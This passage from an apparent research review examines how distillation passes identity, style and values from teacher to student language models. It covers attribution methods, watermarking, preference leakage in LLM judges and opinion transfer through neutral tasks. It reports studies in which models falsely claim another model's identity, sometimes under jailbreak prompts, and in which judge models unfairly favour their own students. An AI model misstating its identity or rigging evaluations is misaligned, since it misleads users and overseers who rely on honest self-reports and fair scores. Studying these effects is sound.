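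In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) applied the same idea to 16 newer models, using hidden or indirect questions and up to three follow-ups. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. The rate fell from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers strengthened identity training between versions, in which case the drops are not evidence of how much either company distilled.

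Even models with no suspected teacher can be unsure of their names. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had no clear sense of which model they were, and were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. Four reasoning models, however, correctly named their model family in 314 of about 320 trials. The name a model claims is a single fact, so a student can learn or lose it without any change to its values or tone.

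### Similar answers

Lee and colleagues also had a judge model rate how closely each model's answers resembled those of GPT-4o in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest at 3.63, followed by Doubao at 3.72 and Claude at 3.74. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 scored by an earlier version of GPT-4o.

To check the measure, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the reference answers. Its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three, so the measure does respond to distillation. But a given score does not imply distillation. On mathematics problems, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had openly distilled from R1, its reasoning model, scored 3.78 for resemblance to R1. Ordinary Llama 3.1 70B scored nearly the same, 3.73, for resemblance to GPT-4o on the same kind of problem,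 and that was the lowest score of any model in that test. The comparison is rough because the reference models differ.

Shared data is the main confound. Two developers who buy ratings from the same annotators, or download the same human-written answers, may end up with models that share a style even though neither model learned from the other. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this objection to similarity tests in *Leave It to the Experts*. They instead compared routing patterns in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. For models with hidden internals, they trained a stand-in to imitate the outputs and examined the stand-in's routing. With stand-ins for both teacher and student, the method identified the distilled model in all nine pairs they built. However, each pair contained exactly one distilled model, and picking it out is easier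 than judging whether a single model of unknown origin was distilled.

### Guessing the teacher from text

In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on the output of one of five teacher models, and then tried to identify each copy's teacher. Measures of textual similarity did little better than chance. Sequences of parts of speech, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and two nouns, worked better. A classifier using common four-word patterns of this kind identified the correct teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by guessing.

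Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, reached much higher accuracy on the easier task of naming the model that wrote a text. Their classifier separated ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with 97.1% accuracy, and with 88.9% accuracy when trained on text with the words in random order. They then fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, which reduced a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, where 50% is chance. They also fine-tuned copies of one base model on answers from either Llama or Gemma, and a classifier told the two resulting models apart with 98.9% accuracy. Since these two models shared a base model and a set of prompts, the difference must come largely from the models that wrote the answers.

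Sun and colleagues also tried the method on models whose teachers are unknown. They left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the others, and used it to find which of them the left-out model most resembled. The classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. But it also labelled 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers as Phi-4's, even though Phi-4 was the one trained on GPT data. The classifier has to choose one of the models it was trained on, and a resemblance between two models doesn't show which one learned from the other.

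Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, added a before-and-after comparison. For each candidate teacher they compute

$$\log p_S(y \mid x) - \log p_R(y \mid x),$$

averaged over tokens, where $y$ is the candidate's answer to prompt $x$, $S$ is the suspected student and $R$ is an earlier version of it. Text that is easy for any model to predict scores high under both versions, so its advantage cancels. The teacher should be the candidate whose text became most predictable, and the other candidates serve as a rough control.

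The method identified the correct teacher out of four for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained. The student's probabilities alone identified the teacher for 28.6% of the students taught by Llama and for none of the others. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, out of ten candidates, for seven publicly released students. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. This seriously limits the method's use with closed models, which often hide their reasoning.

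It is harder to decide whether any candidate taught the student at all. A cut-off that was right 85.5% of the time on the researchers' own students was right only 53.6% of the time on the public ones. Rawat and colleagues nevertheless applied the method to some disputed cases, and they treat the results as preliminary. R1 ranked as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ ranked near the top for R1. They had no suitable earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL instead. The candidates may also have learned from one another, so a highly ranked candidate may have taught the student's teacher rather than the student.

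Rawat and colleagues' method can fail when the earlier version of the student has already learned from the teacher. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, studied 12 models that other groups had made by further training two students of R1. When the "before" model had already learned from R1, Rawat and colleagues' method identified R1 for only three of the 12 on mathematics prompts. Jang and colleagues instead compared parts-of-speech patterns, measuring whether a student was closer to a candidate teacher than the other candidates were to that teacher. Their method needs only text, and it identified R1 for all 12 models on both mathematics and conversation. If it identifies no teacher, one of the candidates may still be the teacher, because the evidence may be too weak to separate them.

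*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) similarly attributes two students of GPT to the GPT family, although one was trained from Qwen and the other from Llama. Such results show that a student trained on a teacher's text and kept some of the teacher's habits of expression. Showing that it also took on the teacher's caution or its view of the job offer would require a separate test.

### Rebuilding the missing comparison

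An auditor who cannot rerun a company's training can try to imitate it. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained 50 "shadow" models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, all from the same base model. They scored how well each shadow predicted the teacher's text, then scored the suspect in the same way. The chance that an independently trained model would look this close to the teacher is estimated as

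$$p = \frac{1 + k}{M + 1},$$

where $M$ is the number of independent shadows and $k$ is the number that score at least as high as the suspect. With 50 shadows, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Every distilled suspect reached it and no independent model did.

The test assumes that the auditor knows some of the suspect's training questions and that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the shadows. The independent shadows, which served as the control, learned from reference answers rather than another model's reasoning, so the experiment does not show that the test can distinguish a student of this teacher from a student of a similar one.

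A teacher's owner can prepare for an audit by watermarking the teacher's output, using a secret key to bias word choices in a pattern that readers won't notice. Web text and shared human data shouldn't contain that pattern unless they include the teacher's output. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports detecting 96% to 100% of distilled models for each of four teachers when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms, and 45% across 24 student designs when it allowed 0.1%.

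### Prompt wording and judge error

A prompt can change a model's style enough to hide its teacher. Rawat and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write training answers under a special mathematics template, then tried to identify it as the teacher without using the template. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers as examples raised it to 75%. Prompts can also distort identity tests. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their jailbreaks invite role-play, so a model may give a false name as part of a role.

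Judges also make mistakes. For DeepSeek-V3, human checkers agreed with the judge on 82% of the answers it flagged under the loose score and 98% of those it passed. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers the model's loose score from 34% to about 29%.

Errors that affect all models equally matter less in a controlled experiment. Suppose a judge mislabels one answer in ten, whichever model wrote it. In the invented example above, the measured gap between the students shrinks from 20 points to 16 and the gap between the teachers from 60 to 48, so the transfer ratio is still 0.33. Errors tied to style do not cancel out in the ratio. If one teacher also writes more warmly than the other, and the judge mistakes warmth for concern about the parents, its student will seem to have inherited that concern even if it has only picked up the warm tone.

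## Inherited style and the judges that reward it

A stylistic preference is a preference for one way of presenting an answer over another when the content is the same. It can concern length, tone, layout, hedging, word choice or the structure of the reasoning, such as whether a model tries several approaches before settling on one.

To separate style from quality, an experimenter can rewrite an answer in another style, keep its claims, and have the judge evaluate the new version. If the verdict changes, the judge was responding to style. But style can also affect quality. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and hedging can affect whether an answer is true, since "this may lower your pension" is a different claim from "this will lower your pension". Judges also differ in what they reward. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four models used as judges and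 found a bias toward longer answers in three of them but not in the fourth, Skywork.

### Imitation models in 2023 and since

In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this idea with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly dialogues that users had posted online. They measured style by comparing each student's answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. Because ChatGPT's own answers to a prompt vary, they used the similarity between two of them as a rough ceiling.

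| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as rated by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, which tests the kind of factual knowledge Wikipedia covers, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, when asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowdworkers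 without expertise or much time could easily miss errors like these.

The students also became less toxic and learned to decline questionable requests the way ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues count this as style, but a refusal reflects what a model prioritizes, so it is closer to a value.

Even in 2023, the failure depended on what the training data covered. When the same 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose to 27%. Later developers had stronger base models and could train students on a teacher's full reasoning. The Qwen3 results showed that on-policy distillation can bring large gains in mathematics, and *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) argues that a distilled student can beat a base model trained directly with reinforcement learning. Distillation now clearly transfers ability, at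 least on the kinds of task the training covers.

Distillation also transfers style. The student in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* used logical connectors and human-like phrases about as often as its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models explore and verify more than their base models, but also overthink and forget more. The same habits can help on the Game of 24, a puzzle that rewards trying many combinations of numbers, and hurt on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Small students sometimes copy only the outward form. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes distilled models that repeat themselves and keep reflecting until they reach the length limit without giving an answer.

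A recent result looks much like the one from 2023. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a 600-million-parameter student learned from a much larger reasoning model how to summarise and label articles. The student closed 58% of the gap to its teacher in summary quality. It picked up the teacher's specificity and ability to identify an article's main point, but not the teacher's faithfulness to the source.

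Stylistic habits can also be easy to spot and long-lasting. In a sample of 200 mathematics answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Rawat and colleagues found numbered "Step" headings in every one, about seven per answer. Jang and colleagues traced teachers' characteristic sentence patterns through the training of several public models. The patterns appeared during SFT and were still detectable after preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

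### Style in on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token the student writes, so researchers can see which tokens training pushes the student hardest to change. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter one as the student. The student wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 mathematics questions, about 11.3 million tokens in all. For each token, the researchers calculated the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, which sets the size of the update.

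They then sorted the tokens by fixed rules. Style tokens included words such as "let's", "next" and "finally", labels such as "Answer", and the symbols for headings and bold type. Mathematical tokens included numbers, operators, variables and technical terms. The average gap, ignoring its sign, was 1.226 for style tokens and 0.347 for mathematical ones, a ratio of 3.5. So the two models' probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 3.4 on a style token and about 1.4 on a mathematical one.

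The ratio was 3.3 with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 5.6 on easier, school-level problems. Style tokens are much rarer, though, at about 0.6 million against 4.7 million mathematical tokens. Multiplying the counts by the average gaps suggests that style tokens received roughly 30% of the total pressure on the two groups, though they made up only 11% of the tokens.

These figures describe the student before distillation began. They show that the student and teacher differed most, per token, in expression, and that the first updates would have the strongest effect there. The analysis doesn't address how much of the teacher's style the student had adopted by the end.

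Fang, Zhong and colleagues used the finding to design a different update. Its size depends on how far the student has already moved from its own base model, and the teacher is used only to determine whether to reinforce that movement or leave it alone. Across five combinations of teacher and student, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 7.8 to 10.4 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. The gain is hard to attribute to a lighter emphasis on style, because the ratio of style to mathematics fell only from 3.5 to 3.1 and the new method also changes which mathematical tokens matter. Without the teacher's check, the student gave answers about six tokens long and scored zero on all six benchmarks.

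Other methods change the teacher or its prompt. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but has access to extra information. *DualOPSD* (2026) lets this teacher adapt during training, which cut the distance between teacher and student on nine formatting features, such as headings, bullets and bold text, by 43% to 67%. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) has a teacher correct the decisions of a student model that operates websites. The teacher sees three samples of the student's writing and is told to match their wording without changing its own decision. The aim is for the student to learn the decision without the teacher's prose.

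### Preference leakage

A student model that has picked up its teacher's style may score higher when the teacher is also the judge. Preference leakage is the inflated score that a judge gives to students trained on data from that judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured the problem in *Preference Leakage*.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Each set of answers was then used to train a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen-2.5-14B with SFT. The students started as base models, so that no earlier tuning would bring in another teacher's habits. The three teachers then judged pairs of student answers to the 500 questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0.

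Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$, when that student competes against the student of $j$. $W_{ii}$ is then the win rate the same student gets from its own teacher. The preference leakage score for the pair is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}.$$

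Suppose each judge prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, with no ties. The first student then wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other model does, an average of 50%. The win rate from its own teacher is 10 points, or 20%, above that average. The same holds for the second student, so the score is 20%. In actual results from AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student 55.1% of the time and Gemini preferred that student 36.8% of the time, giving a score of 18.4%. When the students are about evenly matched, the score is close to the difference, in percentage points, between a student's win rates under the two judges.

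A difference in quality that both judges recognise cancels out. If each gave GPT-4o's student 70% of the wins, the score would be zero.

The table gives the average over the two benchmarks, including three pairs that Li and colleagues added later with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Generators, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
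| LLaMA and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| LLaMA and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Small differences between rows may not be meaningful, because scores shift with the wording of the judges' instructions. When Li and colleagues reworded them, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students rose from 28.7% to 38.7%, and the score for GPT-4o and LLaMA rose from −1.5% to 4.5%. The first pair still scored much higher than the second.

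It is unclear why the GPT-4o and LLaMA pair shows no effect. A pair's score does not show which judge favours its own student. A comparison with human annotators on 100 questions suggested that Gemini favoured its students most and LLaMA least. But even if LLaMA were impartial, a GPT-4o judge that favoured its own student would still raise the score above zero. The two judges must have largely agreed about these students, perhaps because the students' answers did not differ in the features GPT-4o rewards. GPT-4o, LLaMA and Claude cannot all have the same preferences, since the GPT-4o and Claude pair does show an effect. LLaMA's style may lie between the other two.

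Judges vary widely in how they rate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) measured self-preference on Arena-Hard and found values from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrate their own answers.

### Relatedness and training method

Leakage weakens as the judge becomes more distant from the model that wrote the training data. Li and colleagues tested this on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, which had shown 23.6% leakage when each generator judged its own student. In the first test, the students wrote answers, new Mistral models trained on those answers, and the original generators judged the new models. Leakage was 19.3% when the second generation used the original prompts and 22.3% when it used new ones, so most of it remained after a second round of distillation.

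Changing the judges had a larger effect. The score dropped to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closely related to the generators, and to 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are from older series. The older models may also be less consistent judges, and noise alone would pull the score toward zero, so the 2.8% could understate how much their preferences overlap with those of their successors.

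Li and colleagues also varied the share of teacher text by mixing in human-written answers or answers from other models, keeping the total at 30,000. Leakage rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

Smaller students generally leaked more. The score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion among LLaMA 3 students, and from 31.8% at 0.6 billion to 25.6% at 14 billion among Qwen 3 students, though not at every step. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model may learn only the features that recur in every answer, such as the format. That would fit the imitation models of 2023, which picked up list formatting long before factual knowledge.

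The training method had a large effect:

| How the Mistral student learned | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| SFT on the generator's answers | 23.6% |
| DPO on the generator's judgments | 5.2% |
| Four of the generator's answers as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

Li and colleagues attribute the low DPO figure to pairwise training, which other work has linked to less memorisation. A simpler possibility is that the student never trained on the generator's prose. In the DPO condition, the student first learned to answer from human-written data, and the generator only chose between pairs of existing answers, so the student had far fewer chances to pick up the generator's phrasing and layout. The comparison therefore reflects the difference between training on a model's judgments and training on its text as much as the difference between DPO and SFT. The 5.2% figure may not apply when developers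 run DPO with the teacher's own answers as the winners, as the makers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 did.

### What the judges respond to

One possible explanation is that a judge recognises its student's writing and rewards it. There is a precedent in models that judge their own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing better or worse and found that self-preference rose in proportion to recognition.

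Preference leakage does not seem to work this way. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on that judge's data and, in a second test, which of two answers did. Random guessing would score 50% on either test. The judges scored between 41% and 53% on single answers and between 30% and 52% on pairs. LLaMA had the 30% score, which is well below chance. It may have detected a difference between the students and attributed it to the wrong one, but it could not identify its own student.

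The students' answers are nonetheless easy to tell apart. A small classifier, fine-tuned from the 2018 model BERT, correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The answers therefore contain some trace of the teacher, and a judge can reward that trace without being able to identify its source.

Li and colleagues tested how style, format and wording contributed to the leakage by having another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the students' answers before judging. Each rewrite aimed to remove one of these distinctive features while keeping the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after the style was changed, 9.8% after the format was changed and 11.2% after the wording was changed. For LLaMA and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% after either the style or the format was changed,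 and barely moved when only the wording was changed.

So surface features account for close to half of the leakage in one pair and under a quarter in the other. These shares are approximate because any rewrite by a third model gives both students' answers some of that model's style, and the experiment had no neutral rewrite to show how much that alone reduces the score. The leakage that remains after rewriting could come from style the rewriter missed or from content, such as which considerations an answer raises first.

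Consistent with this account, leakage was lowest on mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and higher on writing and programming, where many answers are acceptable. It was also higher when judges cited fairness than when they cited completeness.

### Whether the judge might be right

A judge may prefer its own student's answer simply because that answer is better, which is a serious objection to much of the early work on self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be correct every time, yet early measures would have counted it as biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) checked this on tasks with known answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, and much of the time they were right to. But when a strong model had given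 a wrong answer, it was more likely than a weak one to prefer that answer.

The leakage score avoids the simplest version of the problem, since quality that both judges reward cancels out. But it doesn't show which judge is right when they disagree. If GPT-4o scores thorough answers higher and Gemini scores brief ones higher, each will have passed its preference on to its student, and both preferences may be reasonable. The score then measures a difference in taste, which still makes a ranking depend on the choice of judge but isn't necessarily an error.

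*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that judge models favour answers from their own family, though the size of the bias depends on how it is measured. Models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged one another's answers, but no model judged its own. When each family's answers were taken separately and its own judge was compared with the other three, all four judges favoured their relatives, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points, with Qwen and Yi equal at 7.6. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, but that measure mostly reflected how good each family's answers were.

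Judges still favored their relatives' answers after accounting for human verdicts on the same answers. The two human annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the items, so their verdicts cannot rule out every difference in quality. Predictability was a better clue to the cause. Judges gave each token in a relative's answer about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Nobody has yet varied predictability while holding quality fixed, so something else might make text both predictable and well liked. If predictability is the cause, it would help explain why SFT produces so much more leakage than DPO, because SFT trains the student to write the text to which its teacher assigns the highest probability.

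Public leaderboards provide limited evidence for the same conclusion. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. The three Vicuna models, which learned from ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena, and a GPT-4 model ranked one place higher. With so few models, the shift could also come from GPT-4 generally preferring longer or tidier answers.

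DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) report a null result in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using at most 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. When five judges scored the answers one at a time against a rubric, none met the criterion for favouring its own family or models trained on its family's data. However, all the student models had learned from Claude, so the experiment could not compare them with models trained on another family's data.

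### Correcting the judge

The best evidence that leakage includes real mistakes comes from a test of remedies. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a student related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They then measured GPT-4's error bias, which is the rate at which it wrongly chose the student's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected it. Suppose GPT-4 chose the student's answer in 40 of 100 pairs where people preferred the other one, and rejected it in 22 of 100 pairs where people preferred it. The error bias would be 18 points, and a judge with equal error rates would score zero.

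GPT-4's error bias was 17.8. If it had preferred related students only because they were better, human judges should have agreed with it. The measure does not isolate the effect of training data, so some of the bias may come from GPT-4 favoring features that these students happen to share with other models.

| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
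| Asking for step-by-step reasoning first | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing before judging | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| A correction fitted to similar comparisons | 7.3 |

The warning did not help, as one might expect if the judge cannot recognise its students. Reasoning before the verdict helped a little, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* also found that longer reasoning reduces harmful self-preference. The failure of paraphrasing is harder to explain, because rewriting had cut the leakage score in the earlier experiment. The two tests used different judges, students and measures, and Li and colleagues do not reconcile the results.

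The last two rows both use calibration, which estimates the judge's lean from a separate set of comparisons and subtracts it. A single correction for all comparisons made matters worse. Estimating the lean separately for each kind of comparison reduced the error bias to 7.3, which makes sense if leakage is mild on mathematics and strong on writing. But calibration requires knowing which answers come from a related student, which outsiders often cannot tell.

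An evaluator who does not know which models taught the candidates can use judges from several model families. Awuni and colleagues recommend this. They also recommend showing each pair of answers in both orders, because their judges picked a different winner in 55% of cases when the order changed. When they used a panel in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) trains each judge toward the collective verdict of a group, which reduced the judges' preference for their own wrong answers. Both approaches work only to the extent that the judges' biases differ. A panel whose members all learned from GPT-4o could still favour a student of GPT-4o, even if those members belong to different model families.

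## Values passed on through tasks that contain no opinions

Students can pick up a teacher's layout and phrasing from almost anything it writes. Experiments from 2026 suggest that their values can also shift towards the teacher's, even when the training answers express no opinions. This could happen, for example, when a developer asks the teacher only arithmetic questions, whose answers don't mention immigration, religion or ageing parents. The size of the shift differs greatly from one experiment to the next.

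### What a survey answer measures

In survey tests, a model has a value preference if it tends to choose one group's most common answers over another's. For example, a model that picks the Democrats' most common answer much more often than the Republicans' has a value preference for the Democratic side. The questions often come from OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. OpinionQA also records how people answered by party, education, religion and other characteristics.

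A group's majority answer is a crude summary of its views. If 52% of one group and 48% of the other choose "agree", the two groups have opposite majority answers but nearly identical views. Liu and colleagues, who ran the experiment with opposed teachers, found that Democrats and Republicans had similar distributions of answers on many of the questions in the study.

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question shows which option it ranks highest for one wording and layout. It may favor something else in conversation or act differently when carrying out a task. Sometimes the answer has nothing to do with the question. Before any further training, the three base models in the experiment picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Tuned models are less extreme but still sensitive to layout. Liu and colleagues asked three tuned models the same questions in five formats, and the answers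 with the options reversed differed from those in the other formats about half the time.

### Training teachers with opposite leanings

Liu and colleagues selected questions on which two groups' majority answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. They compared Democrats with Republicans (200 questions), college graduates with people who had at most a high school education (156), and evangelical Protestants with everyone else (104). They split each set in half, trained on 25 rewordings of each question in one half, and tested on the other half.

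The training answers came from two groups, and the share from one group ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The models were base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Some went through SFT alone, and others went through SFT followed by DPO, the reinforcement learning method GRPO, or both in either order. Earlier stages used balanced data, so any imbalance came only from the last stage.

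The agreement score measures the result:

$$\mathrm{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of answers that match the first group's majority and $n_2$ the number that match the second's. Suppose a model answers 100 party questions, matching the Democratic majority on 51, the Republican majority on 34 and neither on 15. Its score is 51/85, or 0.60, although only 51% of its answers matched the Democratic majority. A score of 0.5 means that the model matches both groups equally often.

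On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their data. A Llama model whose SFT data contained 60% Democratic answers scored 0.72, and one whose data contained 40% scored 0.26. The amplification score measures how far a model overshoots its data, which is 12 points in the first case and 14 in the second. The table averages the reported amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups. A model that always sided with the larger group would average 25 points.

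| Training path | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 |

Some of the amplification comes from counting only the top answer. A model that gives the Democratic option a 60% probability on every question will pick it every time and score 1.0. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, and the amplification shrank, most for SFT, but did not disappear. It also persisted when they mixed in five times as many general knowledge questions as opinion questions.

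The two paths that end in GRPO amplify least, perhaps because GRPO had less to learn from. It samples eight answers to a question and compares their rewards, so it gets little information when all eight pick the same option. This is more likely when GRPO follows DPO, which leaves a model very confident in one option.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the amplification weakened and their scores roughly tracked the proportions in the data. They still learned to lean towards whichever group supplied more of the answers.

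The leaning also carried over to questions held back from training, where scores moved in the same direction as the data but usually by less. These scores levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

### From opposed teachers to students

For each pair of groups and each training path, Liu and colleagues chose two Llama-3.1-8B teachers with opposite leanings, such as the ones that scored 0.72 and 0.26. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets. WinoGrande questions ask which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, for instance whether the laptop or the bag was too large. MMLU contains four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, including some ethics and politics, so it is the least neutral of the three. GSM8K contains only school arithmetic problems with written solutions.

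Three small base models then learned to reproduce the teachers' responses. For WinoGrande and MMLU, each response was a single digit or letter. The preference gap is the agreement score of one teacher's student minus that of the opposite teacher's student, here in points out of 100:

| Models compared | Gap on questions from the teachers' training | Gap on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
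| Llama-3.2-3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average gap was positive for every student model, dataset, pair of groups and training path, including on questions that neither the teachers nor the students had trained on. The gaps were small, however. A gap of 3.6 points means the two students differ on roughly four questions in a hundred. The transfer ratio was between 0.02 and 0.09 on the questions from the teachers' training and between 0.03 and 0.13 on the others.

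A teacher's own score poorly predicts how much it passes on. Liu and colleagues matched the teachers' scores across the five training paths to within 0.1, but teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO produced the largest gaps, and those trained with SFT and then DPO produced the smallest.

### Other explanations for the gaps

The fourteen positive averages on each set of questions are weaker evidence than fourteen separate results would be, because Liu and colleagues average the same 135 pairs of students in four ways, by student, dataset, pair of groups and path. Some individual pairs may still have moved in the opposite direction.

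Chance could account for the smallest gaps. When Liu and colleagues retrained their opinion models with different random seeds, the agreement scores typically varied by 1.2 to 7.6 points. If students vary by 4 points and all the pairs are independent, the average over the 45 pairs for each student model would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. By this estimate, the Llama and OLMo gaps are too large to be due to chance, while the Qwen gaps are borderline. The real error is probably larger, because many pairs share teachers and all pairs for the same two groups share test questions.

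A more serious problem is that the teachers seem to have learned to prefer certain option numbers as well as opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the effect of the training data on the agreement score usually reversed too. A model that had learned the content of the answers would have kept choosing the same answers. Transfer was strongest on religion, where the evangelical answer had the higher number on 67% of the training questions. Teachers that leaned evangelical also picked "1" up to 65 percentage points less often on WinoGrande. A student that copied this habit would look more evangelical on the survey without having learned anything about religion.

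Liu and colleagues reply that the gaps were also positive on MMLU, where opposed teachers chose each letter about equally often, and on GSM8K, which has no options. So the students can't simply be copying a preference for one digit. But they might still have shifted towards certain positions in a list, since the survey presented the options in the usual order. Giving the students the survey with the options reversed would help to distinguish such a shift from a change in values.

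The distillation was also far from what a developer would do. The teachers answered only 54.2% of the WinoGrande questions correctly, barely better than guessing, and the experiment kept their wrong answers. Distillation on GSM8K math problems cut the Qwen student's accuracy on such problems from 68.9% to 29.6%. Teachers with opposed values may also have made different mistakes, in which case the teachers' values were not the only difference in how their students were trained.

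### Larger shifts from correct answers

The paired-teacher experiment by Tang and Yen avoids several of these problems because its students trained only on full, correct solutions. The students improved on the kind of exam question they had trained on. With Qwen teachers, the gaps in harm avoidance exceeded 20 points for two student models, several times the gaps in the survey experiment. A third student, Ministral-8B, moved in the same direction.

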